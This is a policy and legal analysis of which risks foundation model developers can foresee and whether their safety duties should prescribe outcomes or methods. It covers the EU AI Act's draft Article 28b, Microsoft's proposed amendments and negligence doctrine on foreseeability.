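# What foundation model developers can foresee, and whether their safety duties should prescribe outcomes or methods

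## Foundation models, the deployment chain and the terms of the dispute

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the best-known kind; others generate images or predict the shapes of proteins. In EU law the term is "general-purpose AI model". The same model can be used in a children's story app, a bank and a hospital, and lawyers and policymakers disagree about which resulting harms its developer should be responsible for. They also disagree about whether the law should require the developer to achieve a result, take a particular measure, follow a process for managing risk, or disclose what it has found.

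Making such a model takes several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model over weeks or months. Post-training then refines its behaviour, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which partly explains why a few companies train these models and many more build on them.

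Developers pre-train foundation models without a particular use in mind. A language model learns by predicting missing words in ordinary text, and its other abilities develop from that. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast this with older, task-specific AI, such as a model for scoring loan applications. The developer of such a model knew the task, often worked alongside the customer, and could foresee the likely harms. They argue that many of a foundation model's eventual uses are hard or impossible to foresee. Much of the dispute is about how far that is true.

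### The deployment chain

The deployment chain is the line of parties from the developer to the person the model's output finally affects. For example, hospital staff might ask an AI assistant about medicines.

The developer trained the underlying model. It has the training data and test results, so it knows which failures its own tests found. It can retrain the model, teach it to refuse certain requests or limit who gets access. It may not know that a hospital is using the model.

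A downstream modifier may then fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data, here perhaps clinical notes. The modifier knows this data and can use it to improve or worsen the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that the modifier can do this without knowing how the developer built the original model, and without the developer knowing. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, European Commission guidance of July 2025 limits the cases in which a modifier takes on the legal role of provider for the modified model.

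The application provider builds the assistant. It writes the standing instructions, connects the model to a drug database, adds filters and designs the screen. It knows what the product is for, but it often knows only what the developer's documentation and public benchmarks reveal about the model. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit from the perspective of firms that buy in models.

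The hospital is the deployer. It knows which staff use the assistant, how rushed they are and whether anyone checks the answers. It can add a check, train staff or switch the assistant off, but it usually can't change the model. *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, points to a risk that deployers of "closed-access" models lack meaningful control over all the processing involved in using them.

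The patient is last in the chain, had no part in the earlier steps, and can change almost nothing. Some laws entitle people in this position to information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a hiring system in which the firm that builds the software receives model documentation, the human resources department receives instructions for use, and a job applicant who asks for an explanation receives one. Each party depends on what the one before it passed on.

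Names for these roles vary. In the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the developer is the "provider" of the model, and a firm that builds the model into a system is a "downstream provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). One company can also hold several roles. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts 1,901 AI incidents by who held which role, counts a platform as the deployer when the platform's own AI answers the public.

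*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single party in the deployment chain has a complete picture. It reports that firms keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, that a firm may not realise it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when components from different firms are used together. It argues that placing the whole burden on any one party would make that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which has an obvious stake in how regulators divide responsibility, funded the work, but the point about components is hard to dispute. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a similar point, that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting.

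### Model level and system level

Engineers and lawyers distinguish a model from the system around it. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The European Commission treats an interface as a system component, so a model with little more than a chat window attached will usually count as an AI system.

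Some arithmetic shows why the separation matters. Suppose a model gives a wrong medicine dose once in 10,000 answers. A million answers then contain 100 errors. If a pharmacist reads every answer and catches 99% of the errors, one reaches a patient. If nobody checks, all 100 do. In symbols,

errors reaching patients = N × p × (1 − c),

where N is the number of answers, p the model's error rate and c the share of errors that the check catches.

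The error rate p is a property of the model, so the developer can measure it before release and try to lower it. N and c depend on the setting, as does the damage from one wrong dose, which varies with the drug and the patient. If a hospital drops the pharmacist's check, the harm rises a hundredfold with no change to the model. Even if the developer cut p tenfold, to one in 100,000, ten errors in a million answers would reach patients without the check, ten times as many as with the old model and the pharmacist.

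This division is a little too simple, though. A model's behaviour also varies with the instructions it receives, the documents it retrieves and the tools around it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that nobody can assess safety properties apart from the surrounding system. So the p that a developer measures on its own test questions may differ from the p in the hospital. The value of c can also change. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review AI output may come to rubber-stamp it. If the pharmacist's catch rate falls from 99% to 90%, ten of every 100 errors get through instead of one.

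The stakes also depend on how the model is used. Piorkowski and colleagues imagine a model with a low rate of false summaries. Those errors hardly matter when it summarizes a film review that someone reads for pleasure, but they may matter a great deal when it summarizes a legal contract.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a strong conclusion from cases like these in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The text of the email can be ordinary, since the harm lies in the linked page, which the model never receives. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes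 a model property*, holds that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The dose example fits the reply better, since lowering p and raising c both save patients. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, where a user hides the purpose and the model-level remedy is weaker.

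### Kinds of risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. By that definition, p is not a risk until somebody adds, or at least assumes, a setting.

In this report, a known risk is one that somebody has already documented in research, an incident report or tests of earlier models. An identified risk is one that the developer in question has found. A reasonably foreseeable risk is one that a careful developer would anticipate, whether or not that developer did.

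How many risks a developer identifies depends on how hard it looks for them. If a model gets one in 10,000 dosing questions wrong, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of finding no errors, while a test of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer that ran the smaller test, or none, could truthfully report that it had identified no dosing risk. The risk may still have been reasonably foreseeable, because a careful developer would expect people to ask a chatbot about medicines.

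The words "reasonably foreseeable" therefore limit the developer's duty to what a careful developer would have anticipated. They also require the developer to look for risks, because ignorance is no defence when a careful developer would have known. Whether an event is foreseeable depends largely on how specifically it is described. Suppose the hospital's label printer drops decimal points, so that 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. A developer could hardly foresee that printer fault, but it could foresee that an error somewhere between the model's answer and the patient might produce a wrong dose.

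*Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a narrower term from Article 3, covers use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The user need not intend harm. For example, a nurse who calculates a child's dose with an assistant sold for drafting letters misuses it in this sense, and quite predictably. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition for leaving open whose intention counts. Article 3 partly answers this by defining intended purpose as the use that the *provider* intends, but a chain can contain several providers.

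A foundation model has no single intended purpose, but *A law for foundation models*, a commentary on the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act, argued that its provider is still aware of certain risks. For example, more than 60% of websites are in English, so the developer of a model trained on them could expect language bias. On that basis, the draft would have required providers to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks.

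### Negligence, and where foreseeability enters it

Foreseeability is much older than AI law and is used mainly in negligence, which is liability for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out the elements of negligence in American law, though details vary by state. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the harm, that the connection was close enough in law (proximate cause), and that there was a real injury. Risky conduct alone gives nobody a claim, so of the 100 wrong doses in the example, the 99 that the pharmacist catches lead to no lawsuit, however careless the developer was.

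Foreseeability enters at duty, at breach and at proximate cause.

The first question is whether the defendant owed any duty of care to this sort of person. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, a 1928 New York case, the court wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". Modern courts mostly assume a general duty not to create unreasonable risks, so defendants seldom win on this element. Choi thinks some courts might still accept that a developer owes no duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen when it released the model.

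A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take the precautions that a reasonably careful developer would take against the dangers such a developer would anticipate. The test is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry practice does not protect it if the whole industry is careless. Choi adds that reasonable care does not extend to cutting-edge research that has not yet become established practice. In the wrong-dose example, the parties would argue over whether a careful developer would have tested dosing answers, and how many.

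The patient must also prove factual cause, meaning that the test or warning would have prevented the injury. Proximate cause excludes consequences that are too remote. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline, gives the test as whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same general type. Poisoning by overdose would seem to pass this test, even if it happened in an unusual way. Choi sees a stronger defence where a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. Choi considers the defence weak where the developer blames the model's own unpredictability, because releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself the careless act.

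Critics have long said that the foreseeability test gives judges too much discretion. *Foreseeability Conventions* reports their charge that a decision-maker can describe almost any consequence as foreseeable or unforeseeable. The label printer is a small example of this.

### Four forms of duty

Courts apply negligence after someone is hurt. A legislature can also write the duty down in advance, in one of several forms. An *outcome-based* duty sets a required result and lets the developer choose the means. A *prescriptive* duty specifies the means. A *risk-management* duty, which scholars call management-based regulation, requires the developer to find, assess and reduce risks through a documented process. A *disclosure* duty requires it to give specified information to the public, a regulator or its customers. The table shows how a duty covering the wrong-dose risk might be written in each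 form, with invented wording and figures.

| Form | The duty | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | The model shall state a wrong dose in no more than one answer in 100,000. | An error rate above the limit, however careful the developer was |
| Prescriptive | Before release, the developer shall put 30,000 dosing questions to the model and have a pharmacist mark the answers. | A missing or smaller test, however accurate the model |
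| Risk-management | The developer shall look for the reasonably foreseeable ways in which the model may cause a wrong dose, assess them, reduce them, and keep a record that it reviews after release. | A missing or careless assessment, or no action on what it found |
| Disclosure | The developer shall publish the model's dosing error rate and tell application providers its known limits. | Silence, or a false figure |

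A developer whose model errs once in 10,000 answers breaches the outcome duty in the table. It could comply with the prescriptive and disclosure duties by running the test and publishing the bad result, without improving the model. The risk-management duty would require it to act on that result, though how much it would have to do is open to argument.

An outcome duty can also apply to the whole system in which a model is used. For example, it could require that no more than one wrong dose per million answers reach a patient. With the same model, the hospital with the pharmacist just meets this limit on average and the hospital without one exceeds it a hundredfold, so the developer cannot ensure that result alone.

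Real statutes mix these forms of duty. The provisions that Gardhouse and colleagues examine apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for certain sensitive uses. Article 15 of the AI Act sets an outcome duty by requiring "an appropriate level of accuracy", but leaves the level open. It also sets a disclosure duty by requiring providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Article 9 adds continuous risk management. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy presupposes a right answer, and that there is none when an AI agent allocates scarce housing assistance. Medicine doses are a more favorable example for outcome duties, because a pharmacist can usually say which dose is wrong.

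People test a duty for proportionality and practicability, whatever its form. A duty is *proportionate* if its burden suits the severity and likelihood of the harm it prevents. In a hospital where nobody checks the model's answers, halving its error rate would keep 50 wrong doses per million answers from reaching patients. Where the pharmacist checks them, the same improvement would stop half of one, on average. An expensive measure might be well worth it in the first hospital and hard to justify in the second, and a developer that serves both has to decide whether to adopt it without seeing either.

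A duty is *practicable* if the party it binds can carry it out with the knowledge, access and methods available to it, at a cost it can bear. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies a similar idea when it assigns tasks to whoever has the information, capability or opportunity to act. The developer runs tests that need direct access to the model or its training data. Downstream firms use the information the developer provides and ask for more where it is insufficient. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can practicably test it with 30,000 dosing questions. It cannot practicably guarantee that the model will never state a wrong dose, or keep a pharmacist at the desk in a hospital it does not run.

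## The view that developers should answer only for risks identified in the model

On one view, most of the harm from foundation models comes from how people use them, so the law should require developers to deal only with the faults they find in the model and leave the rest to those who decide how to use it. Microsoft proposed legal wording for this view in September 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, in response to a European Parliament draft that would have required much more of developers.

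### Article 28b of the Parliament's draft

The European Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, added an Article 28b on the duties of foundation model providers. Before releasing a model, a provider had to show that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks", including risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the "non-mitigable" risks that remained.

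Other paragraphs required the provider to examine its training data for bias, write extensive documentation for downstream firms and enter the model in an EU database. The provider also had to achieve "appropriate levels" of several qualities, including predictability (how well people can anticipate the model's behaviour) and interpretability (how well they can understand why it gives an answer). The article therefore mainly imposed a duty to manage risk, along with disclosure duties and a loosely worded duty to achieve certain outcomes.

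The Parliament accepted part of the case against its own article. In Recital 58a, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, it described deployers of high-risk systems as best placed to understand how the systems are actually used, and so able to spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. In Recital 60g, it justified giving developers duties anyway, on the grounds that downstream firms are in a weak position because they don't control how the developer builds the model. It also cited the models' complexity and unexpected effects. The Parliament thus based developers' duties partly on the same unpredictability that Microsoft gave as a reason to limit them.

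A draft from April 2023, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, would also have required developers to find out how their models were used after release. They would have had to check on business customers by random sampling throughout the model's lifetime, record those customers' intended and actual uses, and monitor public reports of incidents. The June version of Article 28b left out these checks, which were one of the better ways for developers to learn about the risks it required them to anticipate.

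### Microsoft's changes of wording

Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) makes recommendations for the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Commission and the Council of member-state governments agree on a final text. Microsoft accepted some duties on foundation models, and preferred the Parliament's article to the Council's plan, which could have applied the rules for high-risk systems to every general-purpose system.

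It argued that risks are "most often context and use-case specific". Developers should make significant efforts to reduce the risks they know about while designing a model, but they cannot reasonably foresee many of its particular uses, which only the deployer can foresee. The law should therefore require developers to address only the risks they reasonably can during design and development.

Microsoft proposed replacing "reasonably foreseeable" risks, the Parliament's wording, with "identified" risks. Suppose one developer asks its model 30,000 dosing questions and finds errors, while another, whose model is just as faulty, never tests it on medicines. The Parliament's wording would require both developers to deal with the problem. Microsoft's would require this only of the developer that tested, so the duty would no longer penalise the other for failing to test.

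The effect on incentives is easy to work out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dosing test costs €50,000, that a repair costs €1 million, and that the developer sees an even chance of finding something to repair. The average cost of testing is

t + qm = €50,000 + 0.5 × €1,000,000 = €550,000,

where t is the cost of the test, q the chance that it finds a fault and m the cost of the repair. Skipping the test costs nothing under the amended paragraph. A developer might test anyway, to keep customers or to avoid a negligence claim, but the paragraph itself would give it a reason not to.

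Microsoft's version kept some obligation to test, because it retained the words "appropriate design, testing and analysis" and a separate paragraph still called for extensive testing. A regulator could probably have used these words against a developer that ran no tests. It would have had more trouble acting against one that tested thoroughly for some hazards but ignored an obvious one, because the text no longer specified which risks the tests should cover. The phrase "identification of identified risks" is also circular, and a court would have had to guess what it added.

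The second substitution replaces "non-mitigable" with "known". The Parliament's phrase covers only the risks a developer cannot reduce, on the assumption that it has reduced the others. "Known" would also cover risks that the developer could have reduced further but chose not to, which is useful to a customer. But it would leave out any risks the developer had not discovered.

Microsoft also struck out predictability and interpretability, arguing that application developers' decisions heavily influence both. The argument is fair for predictability, since instructions and attached tools change what a model does, but it is less convincing for interpretability. An application provider can display the documents an answer draws on, but only the developer of a closed model can study its internal workings. Microsoft's edit would have left developers with duties on performance and safety, but no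 specific duty to make their models more consistent or easier to explain.

Another change removed the references to independent experts. Microsoft argued that "a strict and blanket requirement" to involve them would be disproportionate, and unworkable because there were so few qualified auditors. The Parliament's recital 60h also described third-party auditing methods as still under development. But Microsoft's objection fits the April draft, which required independent experts, better than the June text, which mentioned them only as an example of an appropriate method. Together with the word "identified", the deletion would have left the discovery of risks largely to the company that would then have to pay to reduce them.

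Microsoft's own annex contains better wording. In it, Microsoft proposed a new recital, 60aa, with examples of the help a model supplier might give to firms that build high-risk systems. One example is information on the supplier's steps "to identify and mitigate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the model", as far as the supplier can reasonably mitigate them through developing or supplying the model. The recital would not have obliged anyone to take those steps, but it shows that Microsoft thought developers could identify some reasonably foreseeable risks and describe them to customers. A duty worded this way would depend on what the developer can control, which was Microsoft's stated concern, rather than on which risks it happened to find.

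### The case for regulating uses

The academic case for this view starts from misuse. In their 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a person with a bad purpose can hide it from the model, as the sender of a harmless-looking phishing email does. Similarly, even a model that refused every request for a falsehood would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model also cannot tell whether an essay question is somebody's homework.

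Training a model to be more suspicious does not make up for missing context. Without that context, the model will help some people it should refuse and refuse others with ordinary requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse where the attack arrives. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which also work against phishing emails that people write themselves.

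Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft Research, reach a related conclusion by considering how regulation works. Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A foundation model can do those jobs, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code, which raise concerns about unsuitable content, invented case citations and security holes. No single goal covers all of these uses. A rule aimed at the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky, so it applies to many uses but addresses each only superficially.

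The uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing used in training. Wang and colleagues regard these as poor indicators of danger. A computing threshold could catch a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little computing to train. Technical rules also encourage evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be as risky or riskier. Wang and colleagues would generally regulate applications and their consequences instead.

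Some technology lawyers had said much the same in 2023. In Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, Luke Scanlon noted that developers anywhere could already get more than 150,000 open-source models. He thought managing risk and "regulating outcomes of use" was the only plausible way forward, and that checking a model against fixed requirements, as if it were a product, did not suit how developers build AI.

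Experimental evidence indicates that the setting matters a great deal. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as email agents that decide whether to trust incoming messages. The study compared ten strategies for writing the standing instructions that an application provider gives the model, in 220,000 evaluations. For one model, the share of phishing attempts it missed ranged from under 1% to 97%, depending on the instructions. A developer that published a single figure for this model would have told its customers almost nothing, but it could have run the same comparison before release and warned them about the worst instructions.

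The objection to technical thresholds mostly does not apply to Article 28b, because the article's risk duty depended on what was reasonably foreseeable, whatever the model's size. The objection to testing models in isolation is more serious. Wang and colleagues raised it about California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can judge this well without considering users, design choices and organisations downstream. A developer under Article 28b would have faced the same difficulty. But they also write that upstream providers should still be responsible for downstream harms, since those providers are few and powerful and can still control what they release. Their argument supports regulating uses, but not limiting the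 developer's duty to identified risks.

### Whether developers cannot know, cannot act or should not pay

The case for a narrow duty combines three claims: developers cannot know the risks of uses they did not plan, they cannot do anything about those risks, and they should not bear the cost. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and they support different rules.

Developers cannot list every use in advance, but a duty limited to *reasonably foreseeable* risks already excludes those that no careful developer would have anticipated. If Microsoft was right that developers could not reasonably foresee many specific uses, Article 28b did not hold them responsible for those uses. Replacing "reasonably foreseeable" with "identified" therefore removes responsibility only for risks that a careful developer would have foreseen but the actual developer did not find.

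A defender of this view can answer that this distinction is hard to rely on. After an accident almost anything looks foreseeable, and a cautious company might respond by documenting thousands of remote possibilities. "Identified" is much easier to apply, because a risk is either on record or not. That certainty has some value, but a regulator could provide much of it by publishing a list of hazards that every developer must consider, without rewarding developers for keeping short records.

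Some evidence from the time of the draft suggests that developers knew a fair amount about their models' risks. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each of 12 requirements. Many providers already listed their models' risks, but few disclosed what they had done about them or how well it worked. None explained why the risks it had left unmitigated could not be mitigated, as the draft's registration rules required. Bommasani and colleagues judged compliance feasible because taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face/BigScience's scores on each requirement gave 42 of the 48 available points. But they assessed only the 12 of 22 requirements that could be judged from public information, and they say this left out some of the most demanding. The study is good evidence that developers could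 disclose more, but only weak evidence that they could foresee what Article 28b asked them to foresee.

What developers can know also changes after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can examine how customers use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is far easier to recognise from the hundreds of queries an account has made than from each request as it arrives. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download cannot monitor use in this way.

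The claim that developers cannot act is strongest for phishing emails, since few people would want a model that refuses to write emails. But the company hosting the model can still suspend an account once a pattern of misuse appears. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, be required to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

The claim is weakest when the model itself makes the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think it makes sense to study the model. They mention an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects in which most models often answered election questions incorrectly. A developer can lower the rate of such errors, just as it can for wrong medicine doses.

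Article 28b also required developers to record the risks they could not reduce. If a hospital knows from such a record that the model sometimes misstates doses, it can keep a pharmacist on the task, which it might not do otherwise. So a developer's inability to reduce a risk is a good reason to excuse it from doing so, but not from looking for the risk or telling customers about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why developers may prefer not to look for risks they can't fix. When a test finds a fault that the developer can fix, fixing it avoids bad publicity. But if the test shows that the model is useful to hackers and there is no remedy, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model with that use, so it is better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that outsiders with suitable incentives should lead this kind of testing, a proposal close to the opposite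 of Microsoft's amendment on independent experts.

The claim about cost is a matter of fairness as well as fact. Wang and colleagues note that the law is generally reluctant to hold creators of general-purpose tools with many lawful uses liable for later harm. Telephone makers are not liable for crimes planned by phone, nor computer makers for crimes researched on a laptop. The comparison works well for a user who hides a criminal purpose but less well for the wrong dose, because a telephone only carries what a caller says, while the model produces the number. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that developers should morally bear some of the social cost of harmful uses, since developers profit from the beneficial ones, but they see no legal tool that would enforce this.

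Article 28b would have required developers to spend money on testing, mitigation and paperwork, but it did not deal with compensation. Developers can do some of that work more cheaply than anyone else. If 500 hospitals use the same model, one €50,000 dosing test by the developer replaces 500 tests costing €25 million in total, though each hospital would still have to check its own procedures. The burden would have been heavier for non-commercial developers, and Microsoft proposed waiving several of the duties for models not placed on the market. That proposal addresses the cost more directly than limiting the duties to "identified" risks, which would have relieved the largest companies as well.

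### Hazards that arise in almost any setting

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs are harmful regardless of context, including sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, then withdrew the example because a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. They add that many developers block all nude images and that this is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas blocking emails would not be. So restricting the model can be sensible even when the harm depends on context, provided that the restriction blocks little of value.

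Wang and colleagues would also allow technical rules where rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. They suggest that filters against intimate images of real people might qualify, and discuss help with biological weapons as another possible case. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor were more doubtful about biological weapons, arguing that the information was already online and the hard steps were in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues agree that physical barriers such as access to materials probably remain, but describe how AI could shorten the planning stages or suggest routes that use uncontrolled ingredients. Developers can test for that kind of help without knowing who their customers are.

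*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues for deciding case by case where in the deployment cycle a measure works best. Microsoft's amendments left unchanged one duty that applied whether or not the developer had identified a problem. This duty, in a paragraph on generative AI, required adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law. It would have covered sexual images of children, but not obviously a wrong dose of medicine, which no law forbids a model to state even though it is dangerous in most settings where someone might ask for a dose.

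## The view that developers can foresee the kinds of harm their models cause

Other legal scholars think a developer can foresee harm without knowing how people will use its model. A developer whose model can run a hospital's operating schedule may not know which hospitals will use it, or how a particular error will happen. But it can foresee that scheduling errors will injure patients, and on this view that is enough to oblige it to take care. The disagreement with Microsoft is partly about what developers know, and partly about how specifically the law should define the accident that must be foreseeable.

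### Describing the same accident broadly or narrowly

In the dosing example, "a wrong dose" and "a printer that drops decimal points" both describe the accident accurately, but only the first was foreseeable. Whether a harm was foreseeable can thus depend on how generally it is described. This is called the level-of-generality problem, and each side in a lawsuit prefers the description that helps its case. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers cases about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and expects victims to describe the risk in general terms and developers to describe the exact chain of events.

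Courts were deciding which harms people could have foreseen long before AI. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, although anyone could foresee that it would foul the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operator did not have to pay for the fire damage. It rejected an older rule that made careless people liable for all the direct consequences of their acts. Instead, it held them liable only for kinds of damage they could have foreseen, and it treated fire as a different kind of damage from fouling.

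In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, described the accident more broadly. Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended, under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and paraffin vapour exploded, severely burning one of them. Although nobody could have expected the explosion, the judges held it was enough that anybody could expect a child who plays with a paraffin lamp to get burned. Abungu cites *Hughes* among several British cases in which courts have favoured people with personal injuries.

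The Court of Appeal soon reached a different result in *Doughty v Turner*, where a worker had knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. The liquid erupted a minute or two later and burned a man nearby. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but held that an eruption from a chemical change in the cover was not, even though both cause the same sort of burn.

In a later case, the Privy Council found that the *Wagon Mound* fire was foreseeable. The owners of ships that burned in it presented evidence that the oil was hard but not impossible to ignite on water, and the court found that a careful ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk. The wharf owner in the first case had little reason to offer such evidence, because if the fire was foreseeable, its own welders, who had started it, should have foreseen it too. A court's finding on foreseeability can therefore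 depend on what the parties choose to prove, which matters when the developer holds most of the test results.

The American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes influential restatements of American law, instead uses a *risk standard* in its Third Restatement of Torts. This standard limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In one of the Restatement's examples, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless because she might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

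Suppose a developer was careless because it never tested its model's answers about medicines. Harm from a wrong dose falls within the risk that made the developer careless, but a nurse's fall over the computer's power cable does not. The court still has to decide how broadly to state the risk, but it can ask what the missing precaution was meant to prevent instead of choosing between two descriptions of the accident.

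### Unpredictability as the developer's choice

Some scholars doubt that any version of the test can work for AI. Yavar Bathaee, for example, has asked how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system's own builders cannot. Abungu replies that the builders themselves create this unpredictability. His argument covers only cases in which an agent with little or no human oversight injures somebody and the victim sues the developer under American negligence law.

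The argument starts from the fact that engineers often specify a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. In an example Abungu borrows from Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, the designer of a coffee machine assumes that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and doesn't consider where the beans come from. Decisions about what to leave out are called *abstraction choices*.

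A developer makes such a choice when it trains a large neural network for accuracy and accepts whatever internal rules the training process finds. A decision tree or a set of written rules would be easier for people to follow, but less accurate or harder to scale up. The developer makes another such choice when it uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for success and letting it find its own strategies. It thereby gives up the ability to specify what the model will do in every situation. Abungu concludes that because developers make these choices for performance and profit, they should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability.

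This depends on whether the developer had a real alternative. Abungu concedes that more transparent designs are usually less accurate or scalable. Nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can draft letters, write software and answer questions about medicines, so the developer of a general-purpose model had to either build an opaque one or not build one. It may be fair to make a company pay for that choice, just as the law may make a quarry pay for damage from its blasting, but this is a better argument for strict liability than for a finding of carelessness. Abungu also says that broader design choices could significantly reduce opacity, but he doesn't identify an equally capable model that is easier to predict.

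The argument is stronger when applied to a single task. Hospitals can schedule operations with software that follows written rules about urgency, so whoever gave the job to a general-purpose agent had a more predictable option. But the hospital or the application provider, rather than the developer, may have made that choice. The argument is also stronger for autonomy than for opacity. A developer can make an agent ask a person before it takes certain steps, which slows the agent somewhat but does not require a different kind of model.

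### The hospital scheduling agent

Abungu wants to change how American courts decide whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care. The judge decides this as a question of law, whereas a jury normally decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the injury was too remote. If the judge finds at the duty stage that the harm was unforeseeable, the case can end before a jury hears it.

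His main example is an AI agent that schedules treatments and assigns operating rooms. It wrongly gives a critically ill heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. The family's chances in a lawsuit would depend on the state.

| How courts decide whether there is a duty | Examples | The family's claim now | Under Abungu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| They presume a duty and do not inquire further | Oregon | Passes the duty stage | No change |
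| They presume a duty, but policy reasons can defeat it | Iowa, Nebraska | Could fail if the judge thinks the value of AI in healthcare outweighs the case for an open-ended duty | Fails only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security |
| They examine the particular facts | New York | Could fail unless the family shows that this scheduling error was foreseeable | Passes, because the death falls within a broad category of harm |

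In a state that examines the particular facts, the developer would argue that the error arose from an interaction between the agent's planning methods and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. Abungu would have the court ask only whether the case involved personal injury from an agent's "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction". Misalignment means the agent acted against what people intended. The family would not have to trace the death to a particular abstraction choice.

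This category seems to cover almost any injury an agent could cause. Abungu accepts its breadth but points out that it leaves out purely financial losses, and that the developer can still avoid liability if it was not careless or the harm was too remote. But a test that nearly every injured person passes does not separate strong claims from weak ones. Courts could reach the same result more simply by removing foreseeability from the duty stage, as Arizona and Wisconsin have done and the Third Restatement recommends.

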